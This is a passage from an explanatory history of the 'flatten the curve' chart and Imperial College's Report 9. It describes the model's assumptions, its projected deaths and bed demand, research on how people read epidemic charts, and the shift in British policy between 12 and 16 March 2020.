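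In *Don't Just Flatten the Curve*, Aaron Edlin of the Berkeley School of Law argued that spending to raise the chart's health care capacity line might save lives more efficiently than flattening the curve alone. By Bach's figures, the United States would have needed 6 to 18 times as many ventilators to cover the peak with no other measures, along with staff trained to use them. Extra capacity could help, but it could not be added on that scale within weeks.

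The shape of the humps also misled people. In Mother Jones' *I have a question about flattening the curve* (April 2020), the journalist Kevin Drum wrote that he had understood from the chart that precautions would delay the peak and leave total deaths about the same. Instead, the projected peak had moved earlier and projected deaths had fallen by two-thirds or more. He asked readers why. Restrictions had pushed R below 1, so infections began to fall almost at once, and neither hump on the chart represents that early decline.

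Boumans traces the problem to the model behind the drawing, whose smooth bell shape goes back to a curve that the Scottish researchers William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick fitted in 1927 to plague deaths in Bombay. In their model an epidemic declines only as people become immune, whereas the first wave of COVID-19 ended mainly because people met less. Boumans suggests that the bell shape may have encouraged politicians to think the epidemic would subside by itself. This influence is hard to prove, but the assumption was present in Britain, where advisers were planning for a single large peak.

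### The British press conference of 12 March

Johnson announced on the evening of 12 March, alongside Whitty and Vallance, that Britain was moving from containing the virus to delaying it. He called it the worst public health crisis for a generation and warned that many more families would lose loved ones "before their time". His message was far darker than it had been nine days earlier, when he joked about shaking hands.

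The measures were much milder than the warning. The government told anyone with a new continuous cough or a high temperature to stay at home for seven days, and advised schools against trips abroad and older people against cruises. Schools stayed open and football matches could go ahead. Ministers said the scientific advice did not support closing schools or banning matches at that stage. Johnson expected that within the next few weeks he would ask whole households to isolate if one member fell ill.

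The chart connected the warning to the measures. Johnson said the aim was to "squash that sombrero", and that delaying the peak by even a few weeks would help because hospitals have more free beds in warmer weather. Vallance said it was neither possible nor desirable to stop everyone catching the virus, since the population would need some immunity. This policy was mitigation, and the government expected a large share of the population to be infected even with a lower peak.

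Bach also used the word "squash" the next day, but he meant stopping the epidemic. Three Australian epidemiologists used it in his sense a few weeks later, in a paper called *Flattening the curve is not enough, we need to squash it* (2020). The chart, too, was used for different policies. In the CDC's 2007 guidance it illustrated a plan for the most severe pandemics that included closing schools for up to 12 weeks, quarantining the households of the sick and cancelling large gatherings, all before cases began to climb steeply. In Britain it illustrated a policy of seven days' home isolation for people with a cough.

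New Zealand moved from flattening the curve to a stricter policy within two weeks, so the chart had not committed its government to mitigation. On 14 March, five days after the animation appeared, Wiles published an article arguing that after flattening the curve the country had to "stop the spread". Health officials saw that the virus was not yet circulating widely and that they might be able to eliminate it, and on 23 March Ardern announced a four-week lockdown.

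Britain's policy of 12 March followed from the influenza planning and the fear of a second peak that had shaped SAGE's advice for weeks. The chart probably did not cause this, but it made the policy easy to present. Anyone who accepted that the lower curve would stay under the capacity line had little reason to ask for stricter measures, and nobody could tell from the two curves whether seven days of isolation would lower the peak by a tenth or by nine-tenths. SAGE's papers of 3 March already compared the beds needed with the beds available, which could have settled the question, and Johnson's aides were soon drawing that comparison on whiteboards in Downing Street.

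### Experiments on how people read epidemic charts

Researchers have tested charts like these on the public, but not on ministers. The one study of the "flatten the curve" chart itself found no sign that it changed what people intended to do. Li and Amanda Molder, whose work Hamilton describes, surveyed a representative sample of 500 American adults in July and August 2020 and published the results in Public Understanding of Science. About 74% had seen the chart. They were no more likely than the others to say they would keep their distance, or to believe that such measures could control the pandemic. But they relied less on their trust in scientists when judging whether the pandemic could be controlled, which Li takes as a hint that the chart helped people reason for themselves.

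The result is weak evidence against the chart. Li and Molder asked people whether they had already seen it, rather than showing it to a randomly chosen group. They asked five months after it spread, when everyone had heard the message in other forms and more than 70% of respondents already said they were very likely to keep their distance. The sample was also small. With about 370 people who knew the chart and 130 who did not, a simple comparison would detect a real difference of nine percentage points only about half the time. Politics seems to have mattered more. UW–Madison's *Can the 'flatten the curve' infographic change social distancing behavior?* (2021) reports that liberal Democrats were more willing to keep their distance than conservative Republicans.

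Experiments on exponential growth are more informative because they randomly assigned people to different instructions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, which had no experimental groups, participants estimated the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

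In the second study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days rather than rising at a steady pace. Their estimates of the growth improved, and they supported distancing more than the control group did (p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in fifty).

The third study is the most relevant to charts. All participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. The correct answer is five doublings, or 32 times the starting number. Half the participants first had to write down a figure for every third day, and their final predictions were 173% higher than those of people who predicted only the final number. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more (p = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so working through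 the steps made the difference. Readers could not do this with the popular versions of the "flatten the curve" chart, which had no scale from which to work out a doubling time.

A chart with real data can still mislead people if they can't read its scale. On a linear scale, each step up the axis adds the same amount, so exponential growth curves upwards. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies by the same amount, so exponential growth is a straight line and slower growth bends towards the horizontal, even while the daily numbers are still rising. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,074 Americans. About half saw the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April on a linear scale, and the rest saw them on a logarithmic scale. When asked in which of two successive weeks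 deaths had increased more, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For an invented disease, where nobody could rely on the news, the shares were 92% and 10%. The linear group also made somewhat better forecasts for the following week, with 41% in the accurate range, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group.

Romano and colleagues conclude that the scale also changes which policies people want. After statistical adjustment, the linear group was more worried about the health crisis and wanted shops to stay closed about 15 days longer, but was less supportive of closing them in the first place. These results are much less reliable than the ones on understanding. The adjustment included participants' answers to the comprehension and forecasting questions, which the scale had itself affected, and this can create differences between the groups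 that the scale did not cause. Without the adjustment, the groups' preferred reopening dates were only about two days apart, and their support for closures did not detectably differ. A Canadian experiment that the paper cites also found that the scale made no difference to support for confinement, although another found an effect on policy preferences.

Other choices of format also affect how people interpret case data. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?*, gave 1,565 people in three experiments five weeks of case numbers as a graph, a table or text. People who saw a table forecast more accurately than those who saw a graph, and the graph left people overconfident, according to Adkins (2023), in *Visualizing a Pandemic*. Adkins also found that many people confused daily cases with the running total, and that a short video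 reduced the confusion. In *Stocks flows and risk response pandemic data* (2021), participants who saw daily cases falling rated the current risk lower than participants who saw the same data as a running total, which can only go up.

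## How Report 9 was built and what it found

On 16 March, four days after Johnson's press conference, Ferguson's team at Imperial published its own version of the two humps in Report 9, with numbers on both axes. Thirty-one people wrote the 20-page report in about four days, as public pressure grew for the government to release the modelling behind its policy. Ferguson later told the inquiry that the aim was "primarily pedagogical". The team wanted to explain how mitigation and suppression differ, and to show that hospitals could not cope with any strategy that left R above 1. SAGE had already seen the simulation and most of its results on mitigation.

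### A simulated Britain

Unlike the SIR model, CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, represents each of Great Britain's 64.4 million residents as a simulated person and follows the virus from one to the next. Ferguson and other researchers developed the original version in the mid-2000s to plan for an influenza pandemic, and his team later adapted it to Ebola in West Africa.

The program divides the map into squares one kilometre across and fills them with people whose ages and household sizes match census data. It assigns each person to a household and a school, university or workplace. Class sizes, workforce sizes and commuting distances also follow national data.

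Infectious people can then pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where they meet people at random but are more likely to meet those who live nearby. Ferguson and colleagues set the contact rates so that each of these three settings accounted for about a third of infections. They relied on influenza data and surveys of social contact because nobody had yet measured where the coronavirus spread. They also assumed that people had twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere. Without that assumption, the program could not reproduce the share of children who caught influenza in past pandemics.

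Simulated people who develop symptoms do so an average of 5.1 days after infection and become infectious half a day before that. A third of infected people never have symptoms, and those who do are 50% more infectious than those who don't. The average gap between a person's infection and the infections they cause is 6.5 days. The model also varies infectiousness greatly from person to person to allow for superspreading. Under the distribution the team chose, the most infectious fifth account for about four-fifths of all infectiousness.

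The team started the simulated epidemic by introducing infections from early January at a rate that doubled every five days. They adjusted the number introduced until simulated deaths matched the official total on 14 March, which was 20 in Great Britain.

With this much detail, modellers can simulate closing schools or confining a household, whereas in the SIR model they can only lower β. The detail matters less for the overall size of the epidemic. With an R0 of 2.4, the SIR formula predicts that 88% of the population catches the virus, compared with 81% in CovidSim, where many of people's contacts are with housemates and colleagues who have already had it. Ferguson told the inquiry that a simpler model would have shown the difference between the two strategies equally well. When the team later used one, the results for Britain were almost identical.

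### Illness and hospital beds

The team based its R0 of 2.4 on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It estimated the fatality ratio of 0.9% using Chinese data and the repatriation flights, and adjusted it for Britain's older population.

Report 9 assumed that 4.4% of infected people would go to hospital and that 30% of those patients would need critical care, which comes to about 1.3% of everyone infected. Among people with symptoms, the assumed share needing hospital care rose from 0.1% of children under ten to 27% of people over eighty. On clinical advice, the team assumed that half of critical care patients would die. They then set the death rate among other hospital patients, which works out at about 8%, so that total deaths came to 0.9% of infections.

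The team assumed that a critical care patient would spend 16 days in hospital, ten of them in intensive care, and that other patients would stay for eight days. They compared the resulting demand with Great Britain's surge capacity of about 5,000 intensive care beds, the most it could provide in an emergency. The 30% figure was one of the most important inputs but also one of the least certain, because it came from a personal communication from Professor Nicholas Hart about early cases in Britain, China and Italy.

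### How the measures changed contacts

Report 9 modelled five measures, alone and in combination. Each changes how many contacts people have in each setting, and most increase contacts at home.

| Measure | Who follows it | Contacts at home | Contacts outside the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case isolation for 7 days | 70% of people with symptoms | No change | Down 75% |
| Household quarantine for 14 days | 50% of households with a case | Doubled | Down 75% in the community |
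| Distancing of over-70s | 75% of them | Up 25% | Down 50% at work, 75% elsewhere |
| Distancing of the whole population | All households | Up 25% | Down 25% at work, no change at school, down 75% elsewhere |
| School and university closure | All schools, 75% of universities | Up 50% for pupils' and students' families | None in closed schools, up 25% in the community |

Most of these percentages were informed guesses. In February the team had told SAGE that, except for school closure, it had no reliable estimates of the effects of such policies, even for influenza, and had picked plausible values. Ray Pawson (2020), who studies how social programmes work, centred his criticism on this in *The coronavirus response*. He objected that modellers treat behaviour as a fixed response to a rule, when people comply, resist, get tired and look for exceptions.

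The objection is fair, but it weakens some results more than others. A SAGE summary of 9 March, *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on an epidemic of Covid-19* (2020), reports that cutting compliance with isolation and quarantine by 20% would weaken a mitigation package by only about 5%. If people complied less than the team assumed, mitigation would overload hospitals even more, which strengthens the case against it. The objection matters more for suppression, because whole-population distancing has to provide much of the fall in R. Ferguson says that with more time the team would have tried a wider range of effects for distancing and quarantine.

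Report 9 ties its simulated measures to intensive care cases, assuming that hospitals test nearly all of their sickest patients. Under mitigation, measures begin once the total reaches a threshold of between 100 and 3,000 cases and end after three months, or four for the over-70s. Under suppression, distancing and school closure begin when new intensive care cases pass a threshold of between 60 and 400 a week. They stop when the weekly number falls to a quarter of the threshold, and resume if it passes the threshold again. This cycle can repeat over two simulated years, while case isolation and any household quarantine continue throughout.

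### Imperial's earlier papers for SAGE

Three weeks earlier, the same program had produced almost the opposite result for SAGE. For the meeting of 25 February, Ferguson's research centre at Imperial prepared *Potential effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on a COVID-19 epidemic*, which the inquiry released in 2023. The paper tested four measures, separately and together, for 13 or 26 weeks, and scored them by how much they reduced total cases and the peak. With an R0 of 2.2 and 26 weeks of measures, whole-population distancing alone cut total cases by 38%. All four together delayed the epidemic by about 240 days but lowered the peak by only 15% and did not reduce total cases.

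The strongest package scored worst because every measure had a fixed end date. The package left nearly everyone susceptible, so when the measures ended, the epidemic returned at almost full size.

In early March the team's modelling began to cover hospitals, deaths and the protection of older people. The table in *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), from the same centre, has columns for deaths and critical care beds as well as cases. *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), the paper for SAGE's meeting of 5 March, modelled measures that each county would start when its intensive care cases reached a threshold.

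Report 9's best mitigation policy was already in that paper, with over-65s in place of over-70s. Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for older people cut peak bed demand by 70% and deaths by 44%, with an R0 of 2.4 and a threshold of five intensive care cases a week in each county. The strongest package, which added school closures and distancing for everyone to isolation and quarantine, again did badly. With a threshold of one case, it cut deaths by only 2% because a second wave followed. The paper described this as a risk of whole-population distancing and recommended starting with case isolation and the protection of older people.

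Its tables gave all of these effects as percentages. A 70% cut in peak demand would be enough if hospitals faced twice as many patients as they could treat, but if they faced 36 times as many, they would still have about 11 times their capacity after the cut. The SAGE summary of 9 March had the same weakness. It warned that demand for beds would probably overtake supply well before the peak, but its tables reported only that the best packages would lower peak demand by 50% to 70%. It also included a chart of four curves whose scale was "illustrative only". The lowest curve, for very stringent measures, stayed almost flat through the summer and was followed by a large epidemic in the autumn.

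### The London School's model

Edmunds's group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built a separate model, so SAGE did not have to rely on Imperial's alone. *The effect of social distance measures on deaths and peak demand* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), prepared for the meeting of 3 March, estimated deaths and hospital demand in England. Ferguson recalls that its results agreed closely with Imperial's.

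The group published a fuller account in June, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020), using an updated version of the model. The model is closer to SIR than to CovidSim. It sorts 66.4 million people by five-year age band and stage of infection in each of 186 counties and similar areas, and uses surveys of who meets whom to estimate how infection passes between age groups. It has no households, so it can't be used to test household quarantine. But it runs quickly enough that Davies and colleagues could show the uncertainty by running each scenario 200 times, drawing R0 at random from a distribution with an average of 2.7.

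With no measures, the median result was 350,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and 95% of runs fell between 170,000 and 480,000. The share infected was slightly higher than Imperial's, at 85%, but deaths were lower, mainly because the model's fatality ratio was only 0.63%. Demand for intensive care peaked at 200,000 beds (range 61,000 to 370,000), while the country had 4,562. Combining school closure, distancing, self-isolation and protection for the over-70s for twelve weeks halted the epidemic in only 12% of runs, and even then cases surged after the measures ended.

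On 11 March, five days before Report 9, the group presented an analysis of repeated lockdowns. On 16 March, SAGE considered a London School paper of the same date, *The impact of aggressively managing peak incidence* (2020). In the published version, a lockdown starts whenever patients with the virus need more than a set number of intensive care beds, and it cuts contacts outside the home by 90%. In the model, measures like those the government announced on 16 March would alone result in 120,000 deaths and a peak demand of 29,000 beds. Adding lockdowns at a threshold of 1,000 beds would reduce these figures to 50,000 deaths and 4,900 beds, but the country would spend 69% of the time until the end of 2021 in lockdown.

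Both groups also studied large events and found that banning them would do little. Davies and colleagues estimated that spectators have about 375 million contacts a year at British sports matches, out of roughly 269 billion nationwide. They estimated that cutting contacts in pubs, restaurants, cinemas and other leisure by 75% would prevent about 1.9 million cases by September, compared with 15,000 for a ban on spectator sport. Imperial's figure was rougher. Its 5 March paper counted pubs and restaurants as mass gatherings, estimated that people spent 5.3% of their time outside home, school and work in these and similar venues, and tripled this to allow for crowding. Ferguson says he based the 5.3% on a very rapid search for surveys of how people spend their time, and kept no record of which ones he used.

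### What changed by 16 March

Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. They explained that experience in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimated demand for intensive care, and that the health service had become more certain how far it could expand.

Ferguson's evidence to the inquiry makes the first reason look weaker. At the start of March, planners assumed that 8% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 15% of those would need intensive care, which is 1.2% of everyone infected. On 13 March the team cut the hospital share to 4.4%, and by the next day it had doubled the intensive care share to 30%, which gives 1.3% of everyone infected. Expected intensive care demand was double what the new hospital share and the old intensive care share would have given, but barely higher than planners had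 assumed two weeks earlier, unless they had also assumed much shorter stays.

The conclusion also holds without the doubling. Under the best mitigation policy in Report 9, demand for intensive care beds peaks at about 60,000, and half of that is still six times the number available.

The more important change was to the rule for ending the measures. The tables in Report 9 give results under both the old rule and the new one. With an R0 of 2.4, case isolation, household quarantine and whole-population distancing lead to about 443,000 deaths if they start early and stop after three months. If distancing resumes whenever intensive care cases rise again, the same measures lead to about 87,000 deaths over two years. The virus and the assumptions about behaviour are the same in both calculations. In the papers of February and early March, a strong package had looked like a way to postpone the epidemic,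 but Report 9 presented it as a way to hold the virus down until a vaccine arrived.

Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, had been arguing for this switch. He wrote a paper for SPI-M-O's meeting of 11 March that called for suppression. He expected that people frightened by overwhelmed hospitals would cut their contacts without being told to, and that a mitigated epidemic would therefore last as long as 18 months and kill between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. Ferguson thought that past epidemics did not support such a long duration, and that Riley's assumptions about the extra deaths in overloaded hospitals would be hard to defend in detail. They also disagreed about how far scientists should argue for a policy. But by 12 March Ferguson had begun to model suppression more systematically himself.

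Riley (2020) made a simpler argument in *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19*, a paper for modellers on 16 March. With so few intensive care beds, he saw "little functional difference" between flattening the curve successfully and continuing to contain the virus. The SIR formulas support his argument, as they supported Bach's. With an R0 of 2.4, lowering a peak of 180,000 patients to fit 5,000 beds would take a 53% cut in transmission, close to the 58% that would bring R down to 1.

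### Deaths and beds under each policy

The table gives Report 9's results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. Ranges show how the results vary with the threshold for starting measures. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later released the files for reproducing the results as *CovidSim Report 9*.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| School and university closure, 3 months | 498,000–501,000 | 156,000–161,000 |
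| Case isolation, 3 months | 421,000 | 122,000 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine, 3 months | 349,000 | 85,000 |
| The same plus distancing of over-70s | 257,000–259,000 | 60,000–61,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for all, on and off for 2 years | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| School closure, isolation and distancing for all, on and off for 2 years | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
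| All four of these measures, on and off for 2 years | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

Report 9 projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States with no action and 1.1 to 1.2 million under the best mitigation. In Britain, projected deaths with no action rose from 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 to 550,000 at an R0 of 2.6.

Report 9 implies that whether closing schools would save lives depended on what the government planned to do three months later. Closing schools has almost no effect by itself in the model. Adding it to the best mitigation policy increases deaths from about 258,000 to about 360,000, because it delays enough infections to cause a second wave after the measures end. Under suppression, it is one of the most useful measures.

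The team expected suppression to continue until a vaccine was available, possibly for 18 months or more. With an R0 of 2.4, distancing would have to be in force for 68% to 89% of the two years. One chart shows weekly intensive care cases rising and falling in waves, with distancing and school closure in force about two-thirds of the time.

Starting early mattered a great deal because patients infected before the measures began would keep arriving for weeks. A threshold of 100 new intensive care patients a week corresponds to about 140 occupied beds if each patient stays ten days. With an R0 of 2.2 and all four measures, peak demand still reached 1,600 beds, more than ten times as many. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that Britain had to act before intensive care admissions passed 200 a week.

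### Checking the 510,000

The headline figure is roughly the population multiplied by the share infected and the fatality ratio:

64.4 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 469,000

This is about 41,000 lower than the team's figure, and matching it would take a fatality ratio of 0.98%. Rounding explains part of the gap, since 0.9% could stand for anything up to 0.95%. The rest probably comes from the ages of the people infected. With Britain's age structure, Report 9's fatality ratios would average roughly 1.2% if the virus reached every age group equally. Report 9 arrived at 0.9% by assuming the virus infects younger people more often. If the simulated epidemic infected older people slightly more often than this assumption implies, the gap would close.

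The American figure differs in the other direction. CIDRAP's *Modeling study suggests 18 months of COVID-19 social distancing, much disruption*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, puts 81% of the US population at about 264 million people. A 0.9% fatality rate would mean 2.4 million deaths among them. Report 9's lower figure of 2.2 million makes sense because Americans are younger on average than Britons.

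The most famous number in Report 9 could be calculated without CovidSim. Woolhouse had done the same sum in January with a higher death rate, and Hammond's note of 28 February contained almost the same total, 520,000. But ministers needed a model to estimate how each package of measures would affect hospitals.

Ferguson and colleagues gave the estimate of 510,000 deaths without a range. Deaths in the model rise in proportion to the fatality ratio, so their range of 0.4% to 1.4% for that ratio implies between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths. The case against mitigation holds even at the low end, because if severe illness were less common in the same proportion, the best mitigation policy would still require about 27,000 intensive care beds at the peak, more than five times surge capacity.

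### The intensive care charts

The argument for suppression rests on two charts of intensive care beds occupied per 100,000 people. In the first, which covers mitigation, a black curve for no action rises to about 280 in late spring, and lower coloured curves show the effect of each package of measures. A flat red line marks surge capacity at about 8. The lowest coloured curve, for the best mitigation policy, peaks at more than 90.

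This is the "flatten the curve" chart with a scale. The best policy lowers the peak by two-thirds, but the peak is still about 12 times as high as the line for critical care capacity. The report's text gives a more cautious figure of at least eight times, based on a more optimistic scenario for critical care. The chart makes it clear that slightly better hygiene or a few extra wards would not close the gap.

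The second chart covers five months of suppression. Its coloured curves are so low that the team added an enlarged panel to show them. With school closure, case isolation and distancing for everyone, demand stays within surge capacity while the measures last. With household quarantine instead of school closure, demand may exceed it. After the measures end in September, both curves rise again, showing a new epidemic later in the year. The team noted that the better a policy suppressed the first wave, the larger the second would be without a vaccine.

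The charts therefore make a much stronger case against mitigation than for suppression. The first shows every mitigation policy failing by a margin too large for any reasonable change to the inputs to remove. The second shows a suppression policy that works only while it is in force. Imperial sent simplified versions of both charts to Vallance on 14 March. A slide deck from Imperial College London also compares 510,000 deaths with no action to 259,000 under the best policy with a single peak.

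### What the model left out

The projection of 510,000 deaths with no action assumes that nobody changes their behaviour as hospitals fill and people die, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. The figure is therefore too high as a forecast. The team also stated that it leaves out people who would die because hospitals had no room for them, and Ferguson believes this omission made it too low for the scenario it describes. He defends including the scenario because modellers need a baseline to measure what a policy achieves.

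The team had little evidence on children, and assumed that they caught and passed on the virus as readily as adults, although they rarely became seriously ill. If children caught or spread it less readily, the model would overestimate the benefit of closing schools. The model also left out care homes and infection inside hospitals. Ferguson says that no SPI-M-O model explicitly represented either before 23 March, for lack of data and time. He also says the team was deliberately optimistic in assuming that three-quarters of over-70s would cut most of their contacts, to show that mitigation would fail even then.

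Report 9 also acknowledged that suppression was "not at all certain" to succeed in the long term. No government had tried anything so disruptive for so long. China and South Korea had shown only that suppression was possible for a few weeks or months.

The report's largest omission was the ethical and economic implications of either strategy, which Ferguson and colleagues said they did not consider. They expected the social and economic effects of suppression to be "profound" and possibly harmful to health, yet they called it "the only viable strategy at the current time". Ferguson accepts that this sentence clearly proposes a policy. The conclusion follows from the model only if overwhelming the hospitals is unacceptable, however harmful the measures needed to prevent it. Many people would agree with that value judgement, but the simulation can't establish it. The Harvard epidemiologist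 Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that the choice between very long distancing and overloaded hospitals was a "terrible dilemma", and that he saw no way out of it with the options then available.

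## The British change of policy, 13 to 23 March 2020

Imperial published Report 9 at 5pm on Monday 16 March, about 37 hours after its main conclusion reached Vallance and Whitty by email. Ferguson says he had no contact with ministers during the pandemic. His team's results reached ministers through the two chief advisers and officials who sat in on SAGE, such as Ben Warner, a data scientist at 10 Downing Street.

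By 10 March Ferguson felt that Downing Street officials were treating the projections as something that wouldn't happen, so at SAGE that day he asked those present whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Later that day he emailed Warner that the plan had a rational basis if Johnson and the cabinet understood that this was likely and still wanted to go ahead. The worst outcome, he wrote, would be to choose mitigation, find the toll unacceptable and have to reverse course in the middle of a national crisis. He wanted politicians to look at the graphs of a mitigated epidemic and say whether they could accept that outcome. He wasn't asking for suppression, and he warned that the cure could be worse than the disease. On 12 March Johnson announced seven days' isolation for people with a cough or a temperature.

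### Friday 13 March: more cases than expected

SAGE met the day after Johnson's press conference and learned that the data behind its modelling were five to seven days out of date. *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020) records that SAGE now believed Britain had more cases than expected and was "further ahead on the epidemic curve", but that the trajectory and the time to the peak were broadly the same.

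The minutes give no figure for "more". With a lag of five to seven days, the true number of cases is 2 to 2.6 times the number in use if cases double every five days, and 3 to 5 times if they double every three days. The reassurance about the peak is also hard to follow, since a country a week further along the same curve has a week less to prepare.

Ferguson calls this meeting pivotal and remembers it as tense and at times heated. The first systematic data from hospitals had begun to arrive, though with serious gaps. There he asked the health service whether it could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios and got a plain "No". Edmunds had brought a paper on repeated lockdowns and tried to put it on the agenda, but SAGE did not formally consider it until the following Monday.

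The minutes record little of this. SAGE recommended isolating whole households as soon as possible and warned that the health service might need "more intensive actions" to cope. But it also recorded its unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Farrar wrote to Vallance the next day to ask whether the minutes conveyed the urgency of the meeting. Vallance replied that he had spelled it out to the politicians in person, as he recounts in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023).

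Britain also stopped testing in the community that day, because the Department of Health had too few tests and wanted to keep them for hospitals. SAGE had just learned that its information about the epidemic was a week out of date, and it was about to lose much of the data it needed to correct this. Vallance says that SAGE was largely "flying blind" and did not know how much information it lacked.

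Warner was at the meeting, according to the attendance list in *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* reports that one senior Downing Street official there wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" on a notepad, and another replaced "NOT READY" with an expletive.

That evening Johnson, Cummings, Hancock, Whitty and Vallance discussed the next steps on WhatsApp. Cummings wanted to tell the public that the government would move "through the gears as fast and hard as necessary" to stop the health service collapsing. He suggested going through the full plan on Monday, up to a complete lockdown if needed to avoid a collapse like the one in Italy, where hospitals were already failing. Nobody in the group had yet seen Report 9, which Imperial was still writing.

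### Saturday 14 March: the whiteboards

On Saturday morning Vallance and Whitty told Johnson that the right time for further measures might come sooner than they had thought. Johnson agreed, but the official note of the meeting shows how anxious he was not to appear to be changing the plan, and he wanted the response to fit within the framework he had announced on Thursday.

The most famous charts of the weekend come from his office on the same day. Phone photographs show Cummings at a whiteboard with Warner beside him. Cummings says that Johnson, several aides and Marc Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty, were also there. He lists no epidemiologist among those present. Somebody had drawn two graphs by hand on one board. The upper one had the words "100,000+ people dying in corridors" on it, and the lower one had a note beside it that a lockdown would lower the rate and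 buy time.

This is the "flatten the curve" chart again, with a death toll added for patients beyond hospital capacity. It is unclear who worked out the figure. It does not come from Report 9, whose estimate of 510,000 deaths excludes people who would die because hospitals had no room for them. Report 9's assumptions imply a higher figure for these deaths. If 52 million people caught the virus and 1.3% of them needed critical care, there would be about 680,000 such patients. Half would survive with a bed, and presumably very few without one. With 5,000 beds in the country, roughly 300,000 people would die who might otherwise have lived.

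The whiteboard estimate was rough and, under Imperial's assumptions, too low. But it was the only one of the weekend's death figures that described what people would see, which was patients dying in hospital corridors. A projected total of half a million deaths had been in official papers for two weeks, and planners had responded by planning for body bags and mortuaries. Deaths in hospital corridors would be a visible failure of government, and the same whiteboard showed a lockdown as the way to prevent them.

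Vallance had meanwhile emailed Edmunds, Ferguson and Medley to check that they were content with Friday's meeting, adding that he wanted "to push for faster action". All three broadly agreed. Just before noon, the number of COVID-19 patients in British intensive care units was still unclear, so the advisers had a clearer picture of projected summer demand for beds than of how many were in use that day.

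Vallance also needed something simple to show ministers, so Imperial prepared slides comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression. Ferguson sent them to the Government Office for Science later on Saturday, and he believes that senior ministers saw them the next morning. The slides included simplified versions of Report 9's two intensive care charts, and the report's central comparison cannot have reached the cabinet before they did.

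### Sunday 15 March: "Plan B"

The modellers worked through the night. At 12.31am Medley wrote to Vallance and Whitty that transmission was growing "faster than all expectation". He thought that within days enough people would be infected to fill the hospitals three weeks later.

At 3.36am Ferguson followed with an email marked "Urgent". He had compared the health service's new capacity figures with his results and concluded that the country would at least have to close schools and universities, isolate cases at home and cut all contacts outside home and work by 75% or more. He could see no way to achieve that without closing non-essential shops, bars, restaurants and cinemas. The measures would last at least four months, and they had to start before intensive care admissions passed 250 a week, which he guessed was less than two weeks away. He wrote that these conclusions applied if the government's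 policy was to stay within the health service's limits. Vallance replied at 5.15am that they needed to think hard about how to respond.

Apart from the death totals, this was the substance of Report 9, but it was milder by the time it reached Downing Street. At 11.12am Vallance and Whitty sent Cummings a joint email with slides attached. For the coming week they recommended household quarantine, protection for older people and strong encouragement to work from home and avoid gatherings. Under the heading "Soon" they listed closing venues, cutting social contacts by 75% and closing schools. The percentages came from Imperial. Ferguson had called these measures the minimum, but Vallance and Whitty proposed them only if the first set did not have enough effect.

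Vallance and Whitty were cautious because nobody knew what proportion of infected people had no symptoms. They told Cummings that if it was very high, the estimates of deaths were much too high. But Edmunds wrote that day that if the data were unreliable, the government should step up distancing faster than it would otherwise have thought necessary. Ferguson wrote again at 1.04pm that the change of policy was inevitable and should happen now.

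Johnson saw an update on the data at 4pm, and an hour later ministers and officials met to decide on measures. Vallance says he told the meeting that the country needed an urgent lockdown, and that he was later sent a message that the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office were "incandescent" with him. The ministers and officials agreed on household quarantine, what they called "soft" distancing advice for everybody, and protection for about 1.4 million people with serious illnesses. Schools and pubs would stay open.

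On Sunday Cummings told Johnson by WhatsApp that Vallance supported "what will NEVER be discussed as Plan B". Cummings described the plan as doing whatever it took to stop the health service collapsing and to gain time to increase its capacity. The emphasis on "NEVER" is consistent with the note of Saturday's meeting, at which Johnson had insisted that whatever came next should look like a continuation of Thursday's policy.

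### Monday 16 March: SAGE, COBR and Report 9

Ferguson sent a draft of Report 9 to Vallance and the SPI-M-O modellers on Monday morning, and SAGE had the draft when it met at 1pm. The minutes, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020* (2020), attribute the change in SAGE's advice to accumulating data, "including on NHS critical care capacity". SAGE now wanted additional distancing as soon as possible. It thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new infections a day, though this estimate was very uncertain. It could not be sure that the measures ministers were considering would keep demand for beds within capacity, but thought they might "get very close". It put off a decision on schools.

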